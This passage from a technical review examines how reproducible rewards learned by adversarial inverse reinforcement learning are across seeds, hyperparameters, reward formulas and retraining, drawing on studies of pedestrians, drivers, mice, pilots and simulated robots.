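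The correlation of 0.84 for planning depths comes from an earlier set of runs trained on all episodes. Kim and colleagues replaced the depths 2, 3, 5 and 10 with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and kept the seed the same. In those runs, keeping the depths and changing the seed gave a correlation of 0.798. Changing the seed therefore altered the learned rewards slightly more than changing the depths, a design choice that readers would expect the paper to justify.

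This comparison may understate the effect of the design choice, however, because runs with the same seed can start from the same initial reward weights, and some of that similarity may remain after training. The same caveat applies to removing Φ on the highway, where the correlation of 0.885 is higher than the between-run correlation of either version. Comparing different designs under different seeds would show whether the shared seeds explain the similarity.

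On the crossing task, removing Φ changed the reward more than changing the seed did, possibly because Φ's shaping term was large there. For the median participant at seed 42, the shaping term's variance was 41% of the variance of f (the reward plus the shaping term), and f correlated with the reward at 0.805. Without Φ, the reward network has to represent all of f by itself, so its output should correlate with the standard reward about as strongly as f does. The observed correlation was 0.807.

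### How much agreement is easy to get?

These raw correlations can overstate or understate agreement. Reward shaping that doesn't change the optimal policy may lower them, in which case 0.847 understates how well two standard AIRL runs agree about behaviour. Computing an EPIC or STARC distance on the same states would help to check this.

A high correlation can also arise just from how often people press each key. In the crossing task, participants moved up in 43% of steps and waited in 41%, which leaves 17% for the other three actions. Suppose two reward networks both assign 1 to moving up and waiting and −1 to the other actions, and each adds independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every action's value in every state. Their correlation would be 0.79, almost the same as SC-AIRL's between-seed figure, although the values they have in common contain no information about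 cars, crosswalks or time.

The real networks probably share more than that, but the correlation alone doesn't show how much. One remedy is to subtract each action's average reward before correlating, which leaves only the differences between situations. Another is to compare the correlation between seeds with the correlation between different people. If two people's rewards also correlated at 0.8, a correlation of 0.85 between seeds would mostly reflect what all pedestrians have in common.

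Some of the more specific findings were consistent across seeds. Kim and colleagues sorted the training states into ten groups by whether the person was on the road and how close the nearest car was. With every seed, both methods' rewards were higher for moving up than for waiting in all ten groups, although participants waited more often than they moved up in six of them. Within each person, the reward difference between moving up and waiting also correlated with how strongly the person preferred moving up. The median rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.61 across the methods and seeds, and the correlation was positive for every participant.

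### Rewards and policies side by side

The policies appear to be much more reproducible than the rewards. In the runs trained on all episodes, SC-AIRL's most probable action matched the participant's in 76.8%, 76.8% and 76.7% of steps with the three seeds, while the rewards from two of these seeds correlated at 0.798. For each of the two other types of router that Kim and colleagues tried, accuracy varied by at most 0.5 percentage points between seeds.

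But the correlation compares rewards one action at a time, while accuracy is the share of all steps that a policy gets right. Two policies that are each right in 76.8% of steps could choose the same action in every step or in as few as 54% of them, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. The router also makes runs with different seeds more alike, because it trains directly on the participants' recorded choices. It is not the whole explanation, though, because standard AIRL has no router and its accuracy on held-out maps still stayed between 0.544 and 0.553.

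A small numerical example by Cao and colleagues shows the same contrast without the complications of adversarial training. They generated a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions, computed the soft-optimal policy for a known reward, and searched from six random initializations for a reward that explained this policy. The fitted reward led to a policy close to the true one but did not match the true reward. The policy leaves 10 of the reward's 50 values undetermined, so the fitted reward can depend on the starting point.

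### When the differences between people are the finding

The highway data come from Lee, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*. They used AIRL to ask whether impulsive people find different situations rewarding. The 47 drivers, students aged 18 to 33, also filled in the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale, a standard questionnaire. Lee and colleagues divided the combinations of speed and distance to the car ahead into 121 cells and looked for cells where the learned reward was related to the questionnaire score. They found four, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.39. For example, more impulsive drivers had higher rewards for driving at top speed close behind another car. When drivers overtook a car within a second of changing lanes, their reward between 1.8 and 1.2 seconds before passing it also correlated with impulsivity, at 0.46.

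Kim and colleagues found a between-run correlation of 0.833 for standard AIRL on these drivers, but this doesn't show that the rewards are consistent enough to support the questionnaire findings. The correlation measures agreement across situations within one person, while the questionnaire findings depend on differences between people in the same situation. Suppose 80% of the variance in each driver's reward comes from a pattern common to all drivers, such as a dislike of near-collisions, 5% is personal and 15% is specific to the run. Two runs for the same driver would then correlate at 0.85. But once the common pattern is removed, only a quarter of the remaining variance would be personal, and the run-specific part would halve any correlation with a questionnaire.

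Run-specific noise can also produce false findings if researchers select results after seeing them. Lee and colleagues predicted the questionnaire score from several reward measures at once. These predictions correlated at 0.72 with the actual scores, compared with 0.48 for predictions from driving performance. But they used only reward measures that had already correlated with the questionnaire in the same 47 people. This favours measures whose noise happened to match the scores, so the 0.72 is probably too high. Retraining the rewards with new seeds and checking whether the same cells and moments stand out would show how much of the result depends on the run, but it would not remove chance patterns in this sample of drivers.

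Kim and colleagues ran this kind of check on planning depth, though not on the reward itself. They measured each participant's *depth shift*, the change in inferred planning depth when another vehicle is near. On the crossing task, the ranking of participants by depth shift had an average correlation of 0.53 between seeds. On the highway it was only 0.20, although SC-AIRL's rewards for the same drivers correlated at 0.873 between runs. A model can therefore learn a reproducible reward and still rank people very differently from run to run.

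The low figure affected the conclusions. The correlation between depth shift and the motor subscale of the impulsiveness questionnaire, controlling for the driver's average score in the task, was 0.34 in one highway run, 0.37 in another and 0.18 in a third. The first two were statistically significant but the third was not (p = 0.24), so a laboratory that had trained only that run would have reported no association.

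### Mice in a maze and pilots in the air

Research on animals has the same problem, since the reward is supposed to show what the animal wants. A popular dataset records ten thirsty mice exploring a maze with 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. Water was available at one location, at most once every 90 seconds. Because the mice switch between goals, researchers fit several rewards, called *intentions*, and estimate which one was active at each moment.

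Researchers tend to compare these rewards between methods rather than between runs, and some of the comparisons are only verbal. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) found three intentions in the maze data, which they interpreted as seeking water, going home and exploring. They describe these as consistent with the intentions an earlier method found. They also report that their model predicts the mice's moves better than the earlier one, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73 on held-out data. This supports their account of when the mice switch goals, but it cannot show that another run would learn the same rewards, because different rewards can predict the same moves.

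*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports Pearson correlations between the reward maps from several methods. The comparison includes a hand-made map with rewards in the expected places and a map of random numbers as a baseline. The new method's maps correlated strongly with the hand-made map and with those from earlier work. The random baseline is useful but easy to beat. If it has an independent random value at each of the 127 locations, its correlation with any other map will usually be within 0.2 of zero. Learned maps vary more smoothly, so two unrelated ones can have a much higher correlation by chance.

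When a model has several intentions, their numbering is arbitrary, so the water-seeking reward might be number 1 in one run and number 3 in the next. The intentions would have to be matched between runs before their rewards could be compared. With three intentions there are six ways to match two runs, and choosing the best one raises the correlation even between unrelated maps. A fair chance level would therefore be the correlation between unrelated maps after the same matching.

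The highest agreement comes from a study of airline data with a much simpler reward. *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies maximum-entropy IRL to flights described by only 27 states, without a deep reward network. When the definition of an expert flight changed, the old and new sets of demonstrations overlapped by only 6.2%, but the two learned rewards had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.91, meaning that about 95% of the pairs that could be ranked kept their order. The correlations also stayed above 0.91 when the share of flights counted as expert rose from 10% to 50%.

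These figures measure sensitivity to the data, whereas Kim and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the seed. The contrast is still useful because replacing the demonstrations should normally change a reward more than restarting the training. The pilot study attributes the stability to the combination of the 27-state description and the maximum-entropy objective. So few states leave little room for two rewards to differ, but they also omit details of the flight.

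## Which design choices and hyperparameters change the outcome?

Anyone who runs deep IRL has to choose dozens of settings besides the seed. In the largest test of these choices, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents. They scored the policies but did not examine the learned rewards, so their results show directly only which settings change behaviour. To judge how the same settings affect the reward, we have to reason from how training works or rely on much smaller experiments.

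### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues used ten tasks. In five, simulated robots run or walk (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid). In the other five, a simulated five-fingered hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each come in two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one with demonstrations from people. Every task had 11 demonstrations, and they kept only every 20th state-action pair to make imitation harder.

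The first, wide sweep sampled 12,083 configurations per task, with each of 57 hyperparameters set independently at random. The second sweep excluded the clearly bad values and sampled another 25,334 configurations per task, varying 43 hyperparameters. Most of the study's conclusions come from this second sweep. A smaller third sweep varied batch sizes and the number of updates.

Randomly sampling the settings for each run makes the conclusions less dependent on any one setup. For example, researchers could compare thousands of runs that used one regularizer with thousands that used another, while the learning rates, network sizes and all other settings varied in the same way in both groups.

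They evaluated each policy ten times during training and averaged the results, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the demonstrator. For each value of a setting, they reported the 95th percentile of these averages. The chance that 13 random configurations all fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95¹³, or about 50%, so this figure is roughly what a user can expect from the best of 13 tries. They also counted how often each value occurred in the best 5% of all configurations. A value that makes up a quarter of all configurations but half of the best ones is probably important for good performance.

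The scores at the end of training show how much the settings matter:

| Task | Wide sweep, 90th percentile | Wide sweep, 99th percentile | Main sweep, 90th percentile | Main sweep, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.99 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| Ant | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| Humanoid | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| Hammer, human demonstrations | 0.12 | 2.03 | 0.46 | 3.04 |

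In the wide sweep, nine out of ten configurations scored 0.18 or less on Ant, although the best ones matched the demonstrator. Scores on the hammer task can be far above 1 because the human demonstrations, some of which probably failed, earned much less than the trained agent's.

The sweeps ran each configuration only once per task, so a configuration may rank among the best 5% partly because of a lucky seed. This luck averages out when each group in a comparison contains thousands of runs, but the sweeps can't show how much two runs with identical settings would differ.

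### Four reward formulas for one discriminator

Orsini and colleagues compared four formulas for turning the discriminator's output D into a reward for the policy. One comes from FAIRL, a variant of AIRL, and uses the discriminator's logit, h = ln D − ln(1−D).

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1−D), used in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| ln D − ln(1−D), used in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
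| ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| −h × exp h, used in FAIRL | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 |

For D = 0.9, the logit is ln 9 = 2.20 and its exponential is 9, so FAIRL's reward is −2.20 × 9 = −19.8.

All four rewards are functions of the same D, but they differ by more than a scale factor or an added constant. When D rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, AIRL's reward increases by 2.20 each time, while GAIL's increases by 0.59 and then by 1.61.

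The difference can change which behaviour is best. Suppose two routes of two steps each lead from the same start to the same goal. On the even route D is 0.5 at both steps, and on the uneven route it is 0.9 at one step and 0.1 at the other. Ignoring the discount, the totals are:

| Formula | Even route | Uneven route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 1.39 | 2.41 | uneven |
| AIRL | 0 | 0 | equal |
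| ln D | −1.39 | −2.41 | even |
| FAIRL | 0 | −19.5 | even |

Potential shaping would change both routes' totals by the same amount, and positive scaling can't reverse their order, so the four rewards belong to different equivalence classes. Two runs with identical plain discriminators but different formulas for reading off the reward therefore return rewards that rank behaviours differently.

In a full AIRL run, the program returns the reward network instead of the formula's output. The formula affects the learned reward only through the policy it trains and that policy's rollouts.

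*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reward formulas steer a policy. AIRL's formula rewards transitions that the demonstrator makes more often than the policy, and equally penalizes those that the policy makes more often. GAIL's mainly gives a signal where the policy does something too rarely, and ln D mainly where it does something too often. Unlike the others, FAIRL's reward doesn't always rise with D. It peaks at 0.37 when D is 0.27 and then falls steeply, so the transitions that look most like the demonstrator's receive the lowest rewards. The paper cites an argument that this makes the policy spread out first and then close in on the demonstrator's behaviour from outside.

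FAIRL's formula did so badly in the wide sweep that Orsini and colleagues left it out of the main one. They suspect the cause is its exponential, which can produce very large rewards, and they found that capping the rewards helped considerably. Among the other three formulas, AIRL's scored best on every task with demonstrations from a trained agent, as long as the program handled the ends of episodes properly, and ln D was only marginally worse.

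Chirra and colleagues also searched for a new formula. They had a language model combine pairs of existing formulas, trained a policy with each new one, and kept the formulas whose policies came closest to the demonstrations. Averaged over 16 seeds, the resulting formula outperformed all four older ones on tasks outside the search. This is useful for imitation, which was their aim, but it also shows that the formula can vary freely while the policy improves, which matters to anyone trying to interpret the reward.

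### Episodes that can end early

On five of the ten tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls or the hand drops the pen. GAIL's reward is always positive, like the constant reward that was enough for the hopping robot, so it encourages the policy to keep the episode going, whereas ln D is always negative and encourages the policy to end it.

The sign of the reward can affect a robot's total more than how closely it matches the demonstrator. With GAIL's formula, −ln(1 − D), rewards are always positive, and a robot that stays upright for 1,000 steps at D = 0.1 collects about 105 in total. One that matches the demonstrator perfectly, with D = 0.5, but falls after 100 steps collects only 69. With ln D, rewards are always negative and the totals are −2,303 and −69, so the second robot scores much higher.

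Orsini and colleagues tested a remedy called an *absorbing state*. At the end of each episode, in both the demonstrations and the rollouts, the program adds a transition to a state that the agent can never leave. The discriminator then also learns how much being in that state resembles the demonstrator's behavior, so ending an episode gets a learned reward instead of an automatic zero.

GAIL's formula performed much better than the others on the five tasks, but this advantage disappeared when the absorbing state was added. Orsini and colleagues conclude that the good scores came largely from the sign of the reward rather than from imitation.

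### Network size, regularizers and learning rate

A discriminator with one hidden layer gave the best results on every task. The number of units in that layer mattered little unless it was very small, and the best configuration used 64.

The regularizers they compared restrain the discriminator in different ways:

- *Spectral normalization* rescales the weights of each layer so that the output can't change by more than the input does.
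- A *gradient penalty* punishes slopes that differ from a target value.
- *Dropout* switches off random inputs and units during training.
- *Weight decay* pulls all the weights towards zero.
- *Mixup* trains on blends of the demonstrator's and the policy's transitions.
- *PUGAIL* assumes that some of the policy's transitions are already as good as the demonstrator's.
- An *entropy bonus* discourages confident outputs.

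Spectral normalization did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were close behind and about equal, which surprised Orsini and colleagues because they had not seen dropout or weight decay used for this purpose. Dropout worked best at unusual rates, removing half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units, and the best weight decay was much stronger than is normal elsewhere in machine learning.

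Regularization made little or no difference on the four easier running tasks, which Orsini and colleagues checked by training 30 seeds with each regularizer and the best value of every other setting. Several regularizers helped on Humanoid and the hand tasks.

The ranking of regularizers also depended on the discriminator's learning rate. With PUGAIL, an entropy bonus, or no regularizer, the discriminator worked best at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, more than a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. With the other regularizers, the rate made little difference. Orsini and colleagues suspect that very slow learning itself acts as a regularizer. Comparing spectral normalization with no regularizer at a fixed learning rate of 10⁻⁴ would therefore overestimate the benefit of spectral normalization.

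*Observation normalization*, which rescales each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, often affected the scores more than the reward formula or the reinforcement-learning algorithm did. It could raise or lower them, depending on the task. On Ant, its effect depended strongly on the regularizer, probably because some regularizers limit how steeply the output can change with the input. If a joint speed has a standard deviation of 0.1, normalization makes its differences ten times larger, so the same limit lets the output change ten times as much for a given change in speed.

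These settings should also affect the learned reward, though the study did not measure this. Suppose a demonstrator is nine times as likely to take one action as another, and the two actions are 0.5 apart in the network's input. AIRL's f must then differ by ln 9 = 2.20 between them, but spectral normalization limits the difference to 0.5, which corresponds to a ratio of only 1.6. Every run would understate the preference in the same way, so spectral normalization could make the learned rewards more similar across runs but all less accurate.

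A very low learning rate might have the opposite effect on agreement. Adam, the optimizer that Orsini and colleagues used, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight needs roughly 100,000 steps in the same direction to move by 0.1. The trained network may therefore still contain much of its random starting function, which differs from seed to seed. Comparing rewards at several learning rates would test this.

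One version of normalization uses means and standard deviations computed from the observations the policy collects during training. These statistics differ between runs, so two runs with identical network weights would give different rewards to the same state. Anyone comparing rewards has to save each run's statistics and use them when computing that run's rewards.

### Why human demonstrations reversed some rankings

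With human demonstrations, GAIL's formula did better than AIRL's. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better with human demonstrations than with a trained agent's, and regularization mattered more. Giving the discriminator the actions as well as the states helped on most tasks with a trained agent's demonstrations but hurt with human ones.

People behave differently from trained agents in ways that make it easier for a discriminator to overfit. They may pause to think, so in some states doing nothing is by far the most probable action and the useful action is rare. Their next action may also depend on more than the current state.

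The recorded demonstrations also varied in length, because people could stop when they considered the task finished. Some lasted more than 200 steps, but the imitating agent always had to act for exactly 200. Orsini and colleagues suggest that the recorded actions were unhelpful because the agent may have had to make the same movement at a different speed.

They offer a similar explanation for the reversal of the formulas. If the discriminator is ideal, each formula makes the policy minimize a different measure of the difference between its behaviour and the demonstrator's. GAIL's formula minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit, while AIRL's minimizes a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the policy ever goes somewhere the demonstrator never does.

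Suppose the person stops after 100 steps, and the agent has to spend the other 100 in states where D is only 0.001. AIRL's formula gives −6.9 per step, or −691 in total. GAIL's gives 0.001 per step, or 0.1 in total, so these steps add almost nothing to the episode's reward.

Only two tasks had human demonstrations, and Orsini and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from them. The result still matters for psychology, where the demonstrators are always people, because the settings that worked best on robot benchmarks may be poor defaults for data from pedestrians or drivers.

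### Settings that help the policy but may lose the reward

Orsini and colleagues also tested the two parts that AIRL adds to a plain discriminator. Including the policy's probability π in the discriminator significantly lowered the scores, while the shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), hardly affected them. Their best configuration leaves out both.

But as they point out, AIRL has these parts so that it can recover a transferable reward, and a score in the training environment doesn't measure whether it does. The configuration they recommend combines AIRL's formula with essentially GAIL's discriminator. That discriminator would contain no reward if it were trained perfectly against the current policy.

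However, they also found that the discriminator worked best when it learned from as many of the policy's old transitions as possible. For example, suppose the policy now matches the demonstrator from the first section, who steps right from cell C 90% of the time and stays 10% of the time, but has stepped right only 70% of the time over its whole training. A plain discriminator trained on all the old transitions ends with a logit of ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 for stepping right and ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10 for staying. It still ranks the two actions correctly, but the gap of 1.35 understates the true gap of 2.20. The size of the gap depends on what the policy did earlier in training, which varies with the seed.

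These old transitions also distort the reward learned with AIRL's own discriminator, which uses the current policy's π. To fit the old data, f has to equal the logarithm of the current π plus the logit above. f is then 0.15 for stepping right and −3.40 for staying, a gap of 3.55. The learned reward would imply that the demonstrator prefers stepping right by 35 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

This is consistent with the finding that the π term worsened the results mainly when used with SAC, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains on stored transitions. A program could avoid the error by storing the probability that the policy gave each action when it was taken, or by using only fresh rollouts.

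### An equal tuning budget for every method

*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) gave seven methods the same tuning budget so that differences in tuning effort would not affect the comparison. It used an automatic search to try 20 configurations for each method on each of four simulated robots, then trained five seeds with the best one. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final return for five of the methods.

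| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 ± 105 | 787 ± 104 | 1,078 ± 326 | 1,107 ± 418 |
| Behavioural cloning | 629 ± 19 | 509 ± 186 | 1,006 ± 12 | 220 ± 24 |
| GMMIL | 591 ± 80 | 226 ± 546 | 1,193 ± 68 | 645 ± 67 |
| AIRL | 270 ± 59 | 24 ± 511 | 445 ± 205 | 322 ± 211 |
| GAIL | 421 ± 183 | −863 ± 638 | 13 ± 1 | 281 ± 211 |
| FAIRL | 499 ± 95 | −1,411 ± 151 | 497 ± 322 | 519 ± 100 |

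Tuning did not remove the variation between seeds. On HalfCheetah, AIRL had a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 511. On Walker2D, AIRL and GAIL differed by 42 points, but each method's scores varied by 211 between seeds, so five seeds are too few to tell which is better.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank used AIRL's formula for GAIL as well, so these two rows differ mainly in the discriminator. AIRL's discriminator did much better than GAIL's on HalfCheetah and Hopper and worse on Ant. The π term did better here than in Orsini and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the reinforcement-learning algorithm here, PPO, learns from recent rollouts. This may also explain why FAIRL beat AIRL on three of the four robots, since Orsini and colleagues found that FAIRL's failure came mostly from combining it with algorithms that reuse old transitions.

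GMMIL, the best method overall, has no discriminator to train. Its reward for a state-action pair is the pair's similarity to the demonstrator's pairs minus its similarity to the policy's own, using a fixed similarity measure. In half of the environments, the automatic search turned off the subtraction. The reward then depends almost entirely on the demonstrations, so different seeds should produce nearly the same one. However, this reward measures resemblance to the demonstrator rather than what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

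The best settings showed no clear pattern across methods or robots, so a user with a new task can't simply copy them and needs another way to choose settings.

### Choosing settings without the true reward

Both of these studies used the true reward to choose or judge settings, but people who need IRL in a real application don't have it. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) studied how well a user could choose settings without it.

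They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine tasks, using adversarial imitation learning and two other methods. They then simulated 100 users for each method and task. Each simulated user tried 25 configurations drawn at random, picked the run that looked best by some substitute for the true reward, and received that run's true score. The substitutes were:

- *Action error*, the difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's in the demonstrated states.
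- *State divergence*, the distance between the states that the policy visits and those in the demonstrations.
- *Novelty*, a neural network's estimate of how unfamiliar the policy's transitions are compared with the demonstrations.
- *Learned return*, the total that the policy earns under the reward from its own run.

State divergence worked best for all three methods. When users also used it to choose the method, the resulting policies scored about as well as the demonstrator on both groups of tasks. Computing the divergence on held-out demonstrations made little difference, so Hussenot and colleagues suggest training on all the demonstrations.

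The learned return was a poor guide for choosing between runs and usually did worse than action error. Hussenot and colleagues explain that the reward keeps changing during adversarial training, so returns from different runs or different times are not comparable. Hyperparameters can also change the scale of the reward, and shaping can shift the returns. A run may therefore have the highest learned return simply because its rewards are numerically larger.

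Copying settings from another task worked less well than choosing them by state divergence, especially for adversarial imitation learning. Settings chosen on Hopper scored 1.19 on Hopper but only 0.12 on Ant and 0.08 on the door task. Settings chosen on the door task transferred well to the hammer task (1.00) and HalfCheetah (1.01) but scored only 0.07 on Humanoid. Part of the drop may come from the seed, because a configuration that did well with one seed won't necessarily do well with another. Choosing settings on several tasks instead of one helped.

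On the hand tasks, every method did much worse when users selected hyperparameters using a substitute for the true reward instead of the true reward itself. Published scores that rely on the true reward for tuning can therefore overstate how well a method will work for a user.

State divergence only partly solves the problem for IRL, because it too measures the policy and not the reward. A user could instead train a new policy on each learned reward and compare the states it visits with those in the demonstrations. This takes an extra training run per configuration but still doesn't require the true reward.

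### Ablations that come closer to the reward

An *ablation* changes or removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) reports several on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The method adds three things to AIRL. The policy learns partly by copying the demonstrator's actions directly, with a weight α. The discriminator learns partly from the true rewards of the demonstrated transitions, with a weight β. The method also adds random noise to the policy's actions before passing them to the discriminator, so that it still trains on bad actions after the policy has become good.

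They varied one setting at a time, with ten runs for each value:

| Setting | Value that worked well | What happened at the extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weight α | about 0.1 | at 1, the adversarial game disappears and performance falls |
| True-reward weight β | about 0.25 | at 1, performance falls |
| Noise at the start of a batch | about 0.9 | |
| Noise at the end of a batch | about 0.08 | 0 was often worse |

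Silue and colleagues note that the best α for the policy may not be the best for the learned reward. A policy that copies the expert well gives the discriminator few mistakes to learn from. They suggest that users decide whether to prioritize fast policy learning or an accurate reward.

In MountainCar, plain AIRL's frozen reward strongly favoured pushing right, and a new agent trained on it never learned to rock the car. This version of AIRL has no Φ, so a fully trained f would be highest for the action that the demonstrator takes most often in each state. If the demonstrator doesn't share the bias towards pushing right, the bias is a sign of poor training rather than of harmless reward shaping. In two-player poker, an agent trained on AIRL's frozen reward lost 0.69 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against one trained on the game's own payoff, while an agent trained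 on Hybrid-AIRL's frozen reward won 0.10.

We can learn little about ordinary IRL from the β results because they require the true reward. The poker experiment used β = 0, so its improvement must have come from the copying and the noise. Varying one setting at a time also misses interactions, such as the one between regularizers and learning rates. Silue and colleagues acknowledge that their settings depend on one another.

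Chen and colleagues found that removing LFIRL's offset, the number it adds to the value of each state, lowered performance on every kind of task they tried. This is surprising in theory, because changing the offset only adds potential shaping, so in a deterministic environment the reward without it should be equivalent. Their ablation did not measure how well the reward correlates with the true reward, although they measured this for nine methods.

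There are several possible explanations. LFIRL caps large rewards before it trains the final network, so the reward is no longer purely shaped. Without the offset, the value of a terminal state may not be zero, and then shaping can change the best behaviour. Even when shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged, it affects how easily a new policy can be trained. Correlations or EPIC distances for both versions would help show whether the offset makes the reward more accurate or only easier to learn from.

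Kim and colleagues compared the rewards themselves in ablations that removed Φ or changed the planning depths, though without a true reward. On the crossing task, they trained the version without Φ with only one seed, so the results can't show whether removing Φ changes how repeatable the rewards are there.

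## Do differences between runs affect new policies, and does averaging the rewards help?

Correlations and distances measure how much two learned rewards differ, but not whether the difference matters in practice. Training a new policy on each frozen reward tests this more directly. If the new policies all score well under the true reward, the differences had no serious consequences in that environment.

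The policy trained alongside the reward is no substitute for a newly trained one, because a series of earlier rewards guided its training. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained new policies on rewards from a GAIL-style method, in the same environments that the demonstrations came from. On Ant the new policy's return was negative, and on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid it stopped improving well before it matched the demonstrator's. They point out that classical IRL finds the best policy for every new version of the reward, so its final reward has in effect already passed a retraining test. Adversarial methods skip this step, so their final rewards come without that assurance.

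### When a bad result is not the reward's fault

A retrained policy can fail because the reward is wrong or because the new training went badly. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *BC-IRL*. In their simplest task, a point has five steps to reach a goal in the middle of a plane, and each of the four demonstrations approaches it from a different direction. They learned state-only rewards with several methods and retrained policies for 5 million steps, once from the original starting area and once from new starting positions. The table shows the final distance to the goal.

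| Method | Original policy | Retrained, same starts | Retrained, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| AIRL | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Maximum entropy, computed exactly | none | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

Guided cost learning, an older maximum-entropy method, had the best original policy and the worst retrained ones.

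Szot and colleagues describe the ± figures as standard errors over three seeds, but AIRL's 0.78 can't be one. The three distances average 0.53 and can't be negative, so their standard error can't exceed 0.53. If 0.78 is instead the standard deviation over the seeds, one run must have ended about 1.43 from the goal and the other two within about 0.16 of it, so no run ended near the average.

When Szot and colleagues extended the retraining on AIRL's rewards to 15 million steps, the distance fell to 0.08 ± 0.01. The rewards peaked near the goal, but they were high along the demonstrated paths, which form an X, and almost flat elsewhere. A policy that started away from the X therefore had little to guide it and needed more training to find the peak.

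Longer training can also make a policy worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper on correcting hand-written rewards, retrained policies with new seeds on the corrected rewards and found them near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic. With much longer training, the pandemic policy improved further but the blood-sugar policy got worse. A retraining score therefore depends on both the reward and the training length, so comparisons between two rewards should cover the whole learning curve.

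How well a learned reward trains a new policy also depends on the learning algorithm. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used either PPO or SAC to learn the reward with AIRL, and either one to train the new policy. It tested all four combinations on altered mazes and altered ants, with five seeds. Rewards learned with SAC gave poor results whichever algorithm trained the new policy, which suggests that the rewards themselves were the problem. Rewards learned with PPO gave results close to those for the true reward when SAC trained the new policy, but noticeably worse results in most of the tests when PPO trained it. The reward was good enough in those tests, so the weaker results came from how the new policy was trained.

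The paper attributes SAC's poor rewards to noisier updates from stored transitions. Another possible cause is the distortion described in the previous section, where AIRL's discriminator combines old transitions with the current policy's probabilities.

### Ten rewards and fifty policies

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned ten rewards for HalfCheetah at each of several training lengths, then trained five new policies on each reward, or 50 per training length. They learned the rewards from preferences, not demonstrations. A program used the true reward to choose the better clip from pairs of 50-step clips, with some randomness, and they trained a reward network to fit 2,000 of these choices.

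One experiment varied how long the original policy trained while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training gave better original policies but worse retrained ones, so someone who judged the rewards by the original policies would have picked the wrong setting.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips caused this. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed fast running, so the network learned little about how to get from stumbling, which is how a new policy begins, to running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from stumbling to fast running.

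This resembles the forgetting that can affect AIRL's rewards, although the experiment doesn't test AIRL. The effect didn't appear in a small gridworld, where longer training eventually increased the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward but the retrained policies did no worse.

Training several policies on each of several rewards, called a *nested* design, lets researchers estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the rewards and how much from retraining the policy. The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

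| Learned reward | Scores of three retrained policies | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 90, 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 50, 60, 70 | 60 | 100 |
| 3 | 30, 70, 80 | 60 | 700 |
| 4 | 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 100 |

1. The average variance within a row is 250. This is the variance due to retraining.
2. The variance of the four means is 600.
3. Some of that 600 is also due to retraining, because a mean of three scores still varies by 250/3 = 83 through luck alone.
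4. The remaining 517 is the variance due to the rewards, about two thirds of the total of 767.

Retraining one policy per reward would not separate the variance between rewards from the variance due to retraining. Training many policies on a single reward would show only the retraining variance. Gleave and colleagues did this when they trained nine policies on each PointMaze reward.

The design also gives an accurate standard error for the overall mean. In the example, the mean is 60 and its standard error is √(600/4) = 12.2, because there are only four independent rewards. Treating the twelve scores as independent would give 7.5, which is much too small. McKinney and colleagues' 50 policies likewise come from only ten rewards at each training length. They plot means with 90% confidence bands and don't split the variance, although their data would allow it.

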